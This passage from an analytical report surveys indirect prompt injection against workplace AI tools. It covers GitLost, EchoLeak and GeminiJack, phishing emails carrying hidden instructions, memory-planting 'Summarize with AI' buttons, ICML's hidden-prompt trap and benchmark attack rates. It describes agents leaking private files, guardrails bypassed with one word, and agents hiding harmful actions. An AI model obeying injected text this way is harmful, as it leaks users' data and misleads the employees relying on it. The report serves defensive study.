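In the last case, no employee has to ask the agent anything. GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private, and outsiders can open an issue to report a problem with a public repository. GitHub Agentic Workflows, launched in 2026, let a team write instructions for an agent that runs automatically when something happens in a repository. In July 2026, Noma disclosed an attack on such a workflow, called GitLost.

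Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository, posing as a sales executive with a list of requests. One request was for the contents of a file in a private repository owned by the same organisation. The agent fetched the file and posted it in a public comment. Sasi Levi, Noma's research lead, told The Register that an attacker only had to open the issue "and wait", according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*.

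The attacker waits for an event that starts the agent. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that in Noma's test, the workflow ran when somebody assigned the issue. An employee sorting through new issues might do this dozens of times a week, and it would feel routine. The leak was possible because someone, who may have changed jobs since, had earlier given the workflow access to private repositories.

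The GitHub agent also had its own access, which stayed in place whether or not anyone was at work, while Copilot and the coding agents used the access of an employee who was present. Limiting what individual employees can open would therefore not restrict the GitHub agent.

The accounts disagree about who was at fault. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls it a critical vulnerability in GitHub's feature, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes it to a misconfigured workflow with too much access. The second view is reasonable, because GitHub's guidance recommends giving workflows the least access they need, and a workflow confined to the public repository would have had no private data to post.

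GitHub says the workflows are built with isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging, and its guardrails were supposed to prevent this sort of leak. Noma got past those guardrails by adding a single word. Limiting an agent's outputs also does little when the agent is allowed to post public comments, as agents that handle issues normally are.

The Next Web reports that no code fix exists. Noma suggested adding a warning to GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not done so when the article appeared. The file in the demonstration was only a README, which usually contains a general introduction to a project, but an agent that can read one file in a private repository can probably read the others.

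### How much the employee does

The table starts with the cases in which the employee does most.

| Disclosure | Who could plant the text | Employee's part | Access used | Boundary that failed | What could leave | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovo document, 2026 | Anyone whose file an employee uploads | Uploads the file and asks for help with tickets | The employee's | Web search turned off | Jira tickets and Confluence pages | Customers can limit who uses Rovo |
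| Slack AI, 2024 | A member of the same workspace | Asks a question and clicks a link | The employee's | Private channels | Messages in private channels | Slack patched it |
| Atlassian support ticket, 2025 | Anyone who can file a ticket | Has a model process the ticket | The support engineer's | Outsiders submit, staff handle | Internal service-desk data | Atlassian issued advice |
| Azure DevOps, 2026 | Anyone who can write a pull request | Asks an agent for a review | The developer's | Marking of untrusted text | Data from other projects | Marking covered only some tools at disclosure |
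| Agentjacking, 2026 | Anyone who can send an error report | Asks an agent to deal with errors | The developer's, including the command line | Error logs treated as the system's own output | Whatever the developer's machine can reach | Sentry declined to change the design |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Anyone who can send an email | Asks an ordinary question | The employee's | Staff-only login and three filters | Anything in Copilot's context | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
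| GeminiJack, 2025 | Anyone who can share a document, invitation or email | Runs a routine search | The employee's | Sharing permissions | Emails, calendars and documents | Google patched it |
| GitLost, 2026 | Anyone who can open a public issue | Once gave the agent access; may assign the issue | The workflow's own | Public and private repositories kept apart | Files in private repositories | No code fix |

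The employee who uploads a file to Rovo is in much the same position as the clerk with the invoice. There is one document from one source, and the employee could decide not to use it. The support engineer and the developers also know which ticket, change or batch of errors they are giving to the model. They are less free to refuse, because handling these items is their job, but they could take more care with one from a stranger.

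With EchoLeak and GeminiJack, the employee is in the same position as the finance director whose search returned the old invoice. The employee only asks a question and the assistant picks out the documents, so "carrier" only loosely describes the employee's role. In the GitHub case, only the person who set up the workflow could have made a useful decision.

The eight attacks are not listed in chronological order. The Rovo attack, in which the employee does the most, is the most recent. How much the employee does depends on the product's design, mainly on whether the assistant chooses what to read and whether it can start work without a request. As companies move from assistants that answer questions to agents triggered by events, more of their tools will resemble the GitHub workflow.

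### What the public record leaves out

The eight disclosures come from only six companies. PromptArmor and Noma found two flaws each. Aim and Cato found one each, and Ravia now heads a laboratory at Cato that used to be Aim's research department. The companies chose well-known products, which bring publicity, and both Ravia's article and the one by Waizel and colleagues end by recommending their own firm's protection. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the flaws, most of which the vendors fixed or acknowledged. But a product's absence from the list is no sign that it is safer. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot, and perhaps nobody has spent that long on its smaller competitors.

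The demonstrations also provide little evidence about reliability, because neither Ravia nor Waizel and colleagues report how many attempts they made or how many failed. To estimate how often a boundary would fail, a company would need a test closer to Anthropic's 25 runs, preferably with more than one prompt.

Some accounts make a research demonstration sound like a real theft. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised a prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". In the same paper, they report that Microsoft had no evidence of real attacks. Both statements can be true, because Copilot was a real product and researchers extracted the data.

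Databases of AI incidents can pass on this confusion. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news reports into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it might have. Its page *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) gives conflicting explanations beside two of the articles it lists, both about the same research by Noma. One calls the flaw a hazard because no harm had occurred, while the other says the weakness was "exploited to cause direct harm". *Living Off AI*, the entry on the Atlassian ticket attack in the third-party catalogue PromptRiskDB, is clearer and labels the attack an exercise.

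The lack of known victims is only partly reassuring because, as with a pasted prompt, the logs might show nothing unusual. Tenet Security writes of its own attack that "every step is authorized", so security software doesn't detect it.

Official vulnerability records may not fill the gap. The main public system, CVE, gives each flaw a number so that companies and their scanning software can track it, but it works best for software that customers install and must update. When an assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can repair it without customers knowing and decides how much to tell them. In its advisory on EchoLeak, Microsoft said that users did not need to do anything and that the purpose of the record was transparency.

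Other vendors have published less. According to VibeCodeHQ, a website on AI coding, a security researcher named Guan reported vulnerabilities in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid a bounty in November. GitHub at first dismissed the report about Copilot, then reopened it and paid in March 2026. Google resolved the problem in its Gemini CLI in late 2025. None of the three assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, so companies that hadn't updated their workflows had no official notice that they were exposed. Guan said those users may never know they are vulnerable or under attack.

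Even a published record may be too short to learn much from. On 4 June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Copilot. Its one-sentence description is almost the same as the one Microsoft had used for EchoLeak a year before. Readers can't tell from it whether the attack began with an email, a document or a link, or whether an employee had to do anything. The public knows about the stranger's email in EchoLeak because Aim wrote about it.

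## Field observation of hidden instructions and the people who pass them on

Some phishing emails now contain one message for the employee and another for the employee's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda described one such campaign on 7 October 2026. The sample looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge an email by its sender's reputation. The email body gave the password for a protected attachment, and opening it could have led to stolen login details or malware.

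The email also contained a hidden instruction for any assistant that summarises the inbox. An employee might overlook the email at first but open it later if the assistant's summary presented it as genuine or urgent.

In EchoLeak and most of the other disclosed flaws, the attacker used an employee's ordinary work to get data out of the assistant, but in the Barracuda campaign the attacker used the assistant to mislead the employee. This attack needs only a misleading summary, so restricting the assistant's access to confidential files or its ability to send data out would do little to prevent it. The employee has some reason to believe the summary because it comes from a tool the company provides.

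Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino does not mention any assistant following the instruction. Barracuda's other examples include an invoice email with hidden text telling the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority task, and a CV with hidden text asking a screening tool for top marks. Mascellino presents these as real-world examples but gives no counts and mentions no victims.

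A second campaign followed on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes how Sublime Security, another email security company, caught a set of fake invoices for around $88,000. The emails mostly went to financial controllers. They impersonated a North American cybersecurity company, posed as messages from the target's own chief executive or co-founder, included an invented earlier conversation, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. These tactics are familiar from invoice fraud, but the emails also contained a hidden instruction for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its PDF to an accounts-payable address at the same company.

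A hidden instruction to forward an invoice internally is a modest request, since an agent that helps a financial controller might forward genuine invoices every day. Egress controls would probably not stop the email, because it never leaves the company. A clerk in accounts payable would see an invoice forwarded from the controller's mailbox and could easily take that for approval, although the controller might never have read it.

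Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never showed the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent doesn't say whether any of the tested models could forward email, how many companies received the invoices, or whether anyone paid.

### What most hidden text in email is for

In the spring of 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime wrote that injection against agents that manage mailboxes was mostly "proof of concept". They put the kind of prompt injection that makes headlines at less than 1%, without saying of what total. Sublime sells protection against prompt injection and has little commercial reason to call it rare, so this statement deserves some weight, but it predates both October campaigns. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that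 criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents through prompt injection.

Most of the hidden text that Bertiger and Wescott describe is meant to get a malicious email past an AI-based security filter. One sender padded a fake cloud-storage notice with text from a real sportswear newsletter, and another used a passage from a romance novel, so that the filter would mistake the email for a harmless newsletter or story. Sublime calls this indirect prompt injection, but neither passage contains an instruction, so it is closer to camouflage. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases that week and had not seen the tactic work.

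Other emails do give the filter an instruction. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told language models to classify the email as benign. This is prompt injection, but no employee passes it on, because the filter reads the email before any employee receives it. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports that attempts to fool security tools made up almost all the injections Sublime was seeing by June.

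Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection direct if it tries to make an agent act, and indirect if it tries to change a security tool's verdict. The October invoices are therefore direct injections under Sublime's definition but indirect ones under NIST's, so adding up different companies' counts may combine different kinds of injection.

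Automated counts can be even less accurate. Microsoft has a detection rule for the kind of invisible characters that researchers have used to hide instructions from people. Matches rose sharply from 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. When Microsoft (2026) examined the emails, it found ordinary phishing with no hidden instructions for an AI. The sender had put the characters inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise the words.

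### Web pages that address machines

The largest count of injected instructions comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. Tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers then checked the matches, partly by hand. Fewer than half were actual injections, leaving 12,075 on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000.

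The researchers added about 3,300 more from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found these by searching for injections directly, so the added cases help show what injections are for but not how common they are. The table gives the purposes of all 15,387 injections. Its rows add up to more than that because some injections have more than one purpose.

| Purpose of the injected text | Injections | Websites |
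|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid or limit reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the model's instructions | 13 | 10 |

Site owners wrote most of this text, mainly to target programs that copy their pages. An employee's agent that reads such a page might return nonsense, which would be a nuisance but not data theft. Attempts to steal information were extremely rare. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 in the whole collection, mainly aimed at customer-support agents, which may have access to customer data. Another 48 injections were meant to promote job candidates to hiring software.

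About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code. An employee who copies an article from the browser doesn't copy these parts, but an agent that fetches the page may receive them, depending on how its software prepares the text. Pasting is therefore safer than fetching for most of the injections in this collection. Fetching was safer for the supplier's invoice, though, because text the agent fetched itself at least had the right tag.

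Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their phrase list would miss most injections in other languages or with unusual wording, and the crawl leaves out most pages behind a login. More importantly for a company, the crawl doesn't include the emails, tickets and shared documents that employees handle. An attacker who wants one firm's payment details has little reason to put the request on a public page and hope someone from the firm visits it.

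About two-thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. Khodayari and colleagues also cite Google researchers who found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the Google report doesn't estimate how common they were to begin with. A model usually carries on with its task even when it reads an injection. In the Khodayari team's tests, the most easily misled were small models reading plain text, which followed 8% of the injections.

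### Buttons that fill in the prompt

Businesses have already used employees' clicks to put promotional text into the employees' AI assistants. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some of these prompts request a summary and also tell the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. Many assistants keep such memories between conversations, so one click could affect the advice an employee gets weeks later.

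Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the senders were real businesses, and one sold security products. This takes little skill because free tools generate the buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

These links are the closest thing to a real user-carried injection among the field observations here. The employee wants a summary and gets one, but the prompt also contains a request the employee never meant to make. That request arrives in the employee's own message, as did the hidden text in the links that Oasis Security demonstrated. Employees could often have spotted it by checking the message box, but people who press a button for a summary have little reason to check.

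The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the memory. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its customers can count clicks themselves by running a search, included in the post, that lists the employees who clicked such links.

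To show the possible harm, Microsoft describes a finance chief who clicks one of these buttons and later commits millions to a cloud provider because the assistant recommends it. Microsoft goes on to say "This isn't a thought experiment", but only the links are real. The provider is fictitious, and Microsoft names no company that made such a purchase.

### 795 peer reviews

In early 2026, the organisers of a scientific conference measured how often a person passes hidden text to a model, using hidden instructions they had written themselves. The counts above don't measure this.

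The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for 2026 on peer reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned their use in reviewing, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or had said they would accept either.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how conference organisers put a hidden instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. A person reading the paper wouldn't see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied out the answer would probably submit a review containing both phrases. The organisers found them in 795 reviews, about 1% of all those the conference received,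 written by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A.

Much like the clerk with the invoice, the reviewers carried hidden instructions into an AI tool, and they also submitted its output under their own names.

### How two phrases can identify a reviewer

The organisers avoided ordinary detectors of AI-written text, which look for a typical style. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method ICML used, explain in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that such detectors would repeatedly and wrongly flag someone who naturally writes a bit like a chatbot, however low the average error rate. Picking a phrase at random for each paper avoids this, because the choice doesn't depend on how the reviewer writes.

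The phrase also has to come from a large enough set. One of the simpler versions that Rao and colleagues tested picks the opening words of the review from 1,200 combinations, so a human reviewer has at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching them by luck. ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews, so at that rate the organisers might have falsely accused more than 60 people.

ICML instead drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A human review could contain several phrases from the list by accident, which makes a false match somewhat more likely. If a review contained six, the chance that both of the paper's phrases were among them would be about one in a billion. Across 80,000 such reviews, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 12,000.

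The organisers calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one Policy A review. A person also checked each flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was commenting on it. Coincidence is therefore a very poor explanation for the 795 flagged reviews. The figure does not show how a reviewer used the model, though, and Agarwal and colleagues claim only that each flagged reviewer used one at some point while composing the review.

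The method also depends on models following the hidden instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues had earlier tested an instruction to include an invented citation, which appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average. When they had a second model paraphrase reviews containing one of their marks, the mark remained in more than 94% of them, so asking a chatbot to reword a review would probably not have prevented detection.

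### Why 506 reviewers cost 398 of them their papers

The organisers deleted all 795 reviews. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because each had more than half of their reviews flagged, and deleted the rest of those people's reviews.

Library Learning Space explains that, with some exceptions, every paper submitted to ICML must have a reciprocal reviewer, an author who reviews other papers. The harshest penalty was rejection of the paper if the organisers flagged its reciprocal reviewer. They rejected 497 papers for this reason, about 2% of all submissions.

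Reports of the case give two different numbers of reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues first wrote in their post that the 497 rejected papers belonged to 506 reciprocal reviewers, then corrected this on 26 March. The organisers had flagged 506 people in total, but only 398 were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The other 108 had reviews removed but no papers rejected. Some of the 398 were presumably responsible for more than one paper, since there were more rejected papers than reviewers.

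### Why the count is a minimum

A review was flagged only if the reviewer gave the PDF to a model, the model obeyed the hidden instruction, and both phrases remained in the submitted text. The count therefore misses reviewers who edited out an odd phrase, and those who asked a chatbot about a paper but wrote the report themselves, although they also passed on the hidden text. If models obeyed 80% of the time, 795 flagged reviews would mean that about 1,000 had gone through a model, even if nobody had edited anything.

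The trap was also public knowledge for almost all of the review period. Agarwal and colleagues describe it as easy to avoid and suggest that it may have caught only the most careless cases. Many machine-learning researchers still fell into it, which suggests that general knowledge of prompt injection does little to stop people from passing on injected instructions. These researchers also had a strong reason to be careful, since many had their own papers at stake.

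The 1% is also lower than the rate for reviews written under the ban (Policy A), because the organisers divided the 795 flagged reviews by all reviews, including those written under Policy B. They didn't publish the number written under Policy A, but if it was half of all reviews, the rate there would be about 2%.

The true number of ICML reviews for which someone gave the paper to a model is probably well above 795. Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024, another machine-learning conference, were written with some help from AI. That figure can't be compared directly with ICML's 1%, because it comes from a different year and includes reviewers who only had a model polish their sentences.

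### How far employees resemble reviewers

Employees are usually allowed, and often encouraged, to use their company's AI tool, whereas the flagged reviewers had promised not to use one and could expect punishment. This difference alone would probably make employees pass hidden text on more often than the reviewers did. The Policy B reviewers would be a better comparison, because they were allowed some help from a model. The organisers marked every PDF, so they could presumably have looked for the phrases in Policy B reviews too, but they haven't published a count.

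In other ways the comparison may overstate the risk. A peer review is long, unpaid and due by a deadline, so reviewers are unusually tempted to hand it to a model. An employee checking an invoice total may need to read only one line. ICML's instruction was also harmless and easy to follow, since a model already writing a review only had to include two phrases. A model might refuse to send payment details to a stranger. The 795 reviews are therefore better evidence of how people handle documents than of how often an attack would succeed.

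The reviewers also chose their own chatbots, and ICML's instruction affected only the text those chatbots wrote. If they had used an internal AI tool, an instruction in the same PDF might have been able to reach a mailbox and a purchase ledger.

### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden prompts later in 2026 and drew public criticism. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who objects to "a trap that presumes bad faith" because reviewing depends on trust. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that won't solve the larger problems of peer review. She thinks people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the most visible part of the process.

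Nihar Shah, who co-invented the method and led the ICML effort, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and had caught hundreds of reviewers. He also reported "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews copied from a chatbot. He may be right, but this is his own impression, and The Transmitter cites no poll. His reply also doesn't really answer Auer, because a trap can catch many people and still damage trust among the rest.

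Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which made some of the hidden prompts visible. He assumed the authors had planted them to win a favourable review, as some researchers have been caught doing, and initially rejected the first paper. He withdrew his objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and seeing other reviewers discuss them online. The NeurIPS committee has told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise individual papers.

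A careful reader who happened to find the hidden text still blamed the wrong people because the file didn't record who had added it. A clerk who found a strange request in an invoice could make the same mistake and accuse the supplier when an intruder had broken into the supplier's mailbox.

### A warning inside company documents

Eye Security, a European security company, has used hidden instructions to warn its own staff rather than catch them. It was concerned about employees uploading company documents to personal AI tools it hadn't approved. *Battling Shadow AI* (van Doorn, 2025) explains that the company changed the settings of Confluence, where it keeps internal pages, so that every page exported as a PDF would contain a hidden instruction for any AI model to begin its answer with a warning about sharing confidential data.

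The staff then went on holiday and forgot about the warning. Afterwards, one of them exported the notes of a meeting he had missed and asked the company's approved assistant to summarise them. The warning, which he had set up himself some weeks earlier, appeared at the top of the summary.

This is one anecdote, but it fits the behaviour of the ICML reviewers. The employee knew about prompt injection and about this particular instruction, and he still passed it to a model without thinking of it. He wanted to know what had happened at the meeting, and he was doing nothing wrong, since both the document and the tool were the company's own.

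Eye Security then tested similar warnings with dozens of models and file types. Most models displayed them reasonably well, but results varied with the product and format. Some models flagged the hidden text as suspicious and ignored it, which Van Doorn expects to happen more often as AI companies improve their defences. The warning relies on the same weakness as an attack, so a model that learned to ignore all instructions in documents would also ignore the warning.

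Eye Security also wanted to know when someone had uploaded a document, so it tested instructions that would make the model contact the company's server. Many models refused to answer at all when asked to visit an outside link. A reliable signal would have let the company count its own staff's uploads, but van Doorn reports no such figure.

Of these sources, ICML therefore has the best count of people passing hidden text to a model, and it has no security product to sell. None of the sources has a matching figure for employees. Barracuda, Sublime and Microsoft describe what outsiders send, and Khodayari and colleagues count what is on the web. A general survey of AI use at work would only partly help, because someone who asks a chatbot to draft a birthday message and someone who pastes in a supplier's contract would both answer that they use AI. It would be more useful to ask employees how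 many documents from outside the company they give to the tool in an ordinary week.

A company could answer part of this from its internal tool's records, without hiding anything in a document. If the tool logs each file it opens, the company can count how many came from outside senders. Pasted text is harder to count because the log shows only that the employee sent it.

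## Experiments on how often models obey injected text

An outsider's text can reach an internal AI tool without doing harm, because the model may ignore any instructions in it. Researchers have measured how often models obey, and attack success rates range from below 1% to above 90%. The rate depends partly on the model, but also heavily on the attack. Several models that almost never obeyed one planted message obeyed other attacks about a third of the time.

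### One line in a Word file

An early study, *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested a situation close to that of an employee uploading a document. The researchers put a single instruction in the middle of an ordinary Word file, uploaded the file to seven chat services through their normal websites, and asked for something routine such as a summary. The four instructions they tried told the model to refuse the task, reply with an unrelated sentence, send the user to another website, or describe the document as worthless.

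Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four injected instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two and Perplexity one, while ChatGPT and Claude ignored them all. In a further test, Grok 3 took a password from earlier in the conversation and put it in a link, which would have sent the password to the linked site if the user had clicked.

Lian and colleagues report only a yes or no for each service and instruction. Kimi's answers varied when they repeated the same test, so a "yes" could mean the attack worked every time or only sometimes. They describe the problem as involving uploaded or pasted text, but they tested only uploads.

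### 464 people against 13 models

The largest of the recent experiments is a public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which an agent does an ordinary job and the attacker controls one piece of what it reads, such as an email, a code file or part of a web page. In one scenario, the user asks about urgent emails. The attacker, writing as the sender of a marketing email, has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

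Attackers could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or roughly 3%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

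For most scenarios, these rates leave out attacks in which the agent took the harmful action but mentioned it in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in only about half of those. The more resistant models took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. Telling a company that its payment details have already gone to a stranger does little to help it, so these higher figures are a better guide to the harm.

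Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because real attackers rarely see the conversation they are trying to hijack. The organisers had also asked AI providers to switch off their protective filters. But the average includes attempts by beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker with the same view of the conversation could do much better than average.

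The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the original models and two new ones. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44–81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses would therefore do best to practise on a model that resists most attacks.

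Gemini 3 Pro, which came out too late for the competition, obeyed 16% of the injections in the collection, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models aren't necessarily safer, though. Across all the models, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to resistance to injection, and that could easily have been chance. Resistance depended more on which company trained the model.

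### Asking for full marks

Injected text can also do harm when the model has no tools, if an employee relies on the model's judgement of a job application or a tender. Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *This is an Excellent Paper*, a report from the Wharton business school. They had models mark 72 student essays and 72 longer research papers out of ten, first unaltered and then with an added demand for full marks. The demand was either one sentence or a long, domineering paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the text. They ran each combination ten times, for roughly 40,000 trials.

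The three leading models tested raised the marks they gave by only 2.6 percentage points on average, or about a quarter of a mark out of ten. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed its marks. Gemini 3 Pro added more than ten points when the long paragraph came at the beginning or middle of a research paper. GPT-4o mini, an older, smaller model, added nearly 20 points on average, or about two marks. A company that used a cheap model to screen hundreds of CVs could therefore have a serious problem even if its main assistant rarely followed injected instructions.

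The average rise in marks shows whether an applicant would gain from trying an injection, and with most of these models the gain was negligible. It doesn't give the attack success rate, because a few large jumps can produce the same average as many small ones.

Models that resisted the injection almost never mentioned it. The leading models mentioned it in 1.4% of trials, and Opus 4.5 in 0.1%. A recruiter whose tool ignored an instruction an applicant had planted in a CV would usually not learn it was there, and might well pass the CV to a colleague with a less resistant tool.

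### Attacks on office work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026, covers much newer models. The company took tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional work, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real products. For example, an agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data and installing ransomware.

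Attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, 15.2% against Meta's Muse Wonder and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Given the margins of error, the order of Argon, Astra and Fable could be due to chance, but the gap between any of them and Grok 4.5 could not.

The security company Alice tested eight models on 147 hostile scenarios from seven industries, and every model failed in most of them (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026).

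Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate in the competition included every failed idea that participants tried, whereas a benchmark normally consists of attacks that its makers expect to work. Claude therefore hasn't necessarily become easier to attack since then. PromptArmor and Alice both sell protection for AI systems, and PromptArmor presents its high success rates as a selling point. Their results show that good attacks on current models exist, but are little help in estimating what share of the injections in a company's inbox would work.

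Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), on a new open model, shows how much the choice of attack matters. It describes two tests that planted one fixed message in tool output for every model. FrontierBreach includes four of the same models.

| Model | Success rate in FrontierBreach | Success rates in Reflection's two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 30.5% | 0.6% and 0.4% |
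| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | 0.0% and 0.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.1% | 0.1% and 0.0% |
| Beam | 72.9% | 3.1% and 3.6% |

The tasks and the software running the agents also differed, so the attacks may not explain the whole gap. Reflection AI warns against concluding that the problem is nearly solved, as a buyer who saw only the right-hand column might. It writes that its results don't cover attackers who adapt their text to the model.

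### Why crude commands mostly fail

Reflection's message came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark from 2024. Developers have had two years to train models against messages like it, and a model trained on many examples of an attack can learn to recognise its style. The message's instructions, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address, were also unrelated to the user's task.

When injected text resembles ordinary business content, the model has fewer signs that it is an attack. Work email is full of legitimate instructions, as the researchers who discovered EchoLeak found when they got past Microsoft's filter. In the competition, the harmful action was always related to the agent's existing task. For example, an agent sorting email often has good reason to mark a message as read, so it has to notice that this particular message matters to the user.

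An experiment with automated attacks supports part of this explanation. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, compared two methods of searching for injections. GCG uses the target model's internal calculations to change small pieces of text until the model is more likely to comply, which produces mostly gibberish wrapped around the attacker's request. TAP uses a second language model to write an injection in normal sentences and revise it based on the target's response. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%.

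This experiment is better evidence for the value of feedback than for the value of businesslike writing. Hofer and colleagues attribute readable text's advantage over GCG to GCG's search, which was unstable with a reasonable amount of computing power. A longer search might have narrowed the gap. The readable attack they print as an example is also a blunt claim to authority that doesn't resemble a supplier's letter.

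Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded about 5% of the time, and attacks the researchers developed on small open models didn't work on it. An attacker would probably need to develop attacks on a strong model, but anyone can buy access to one.

The competition also provides some evidence that an attack need not look like business. The most widely successful template, which was nothing like office correspondence, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Another group of attacks, which began with harmless material such as a job application, also worked on nine models but in only three scenarios. A strange message may succeed if developers haven't yet trained models against it. Dziemian and colleagues left for later work how success depends on the fit between the attacker's request and the user's task, so the advantage of businesslike text is plausible but unmeasured.

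### When the attacker talks to the agent

An attacker can also combine injection with ordinary scam tactics. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) simulates banking, shopping and messaging apps in which an agent manages its user's money and accounts. Another model, GPT-5.4, plays a fraudster who impersonates someone the user trusts, starting with small requests and moving to larger ones. In half the runs, the fraudster's messages also include commands aimed at the agent.

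The table shows results for five of the 11 models on the 160 Chinese-language tasks. An attack counts as a success if the agent makes any unauthorised payment or leaks sensitive information such as a password.

| Model | Success, persuasion only | Success, with injection | Average loss, persuasion only | Average loss, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | ¥67 | ¥437 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | ¥53 | ¥496 |
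| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | ¥142 | ¥46 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | ¥1,207 | ¥506 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | ¥3,094 | ¥674 |

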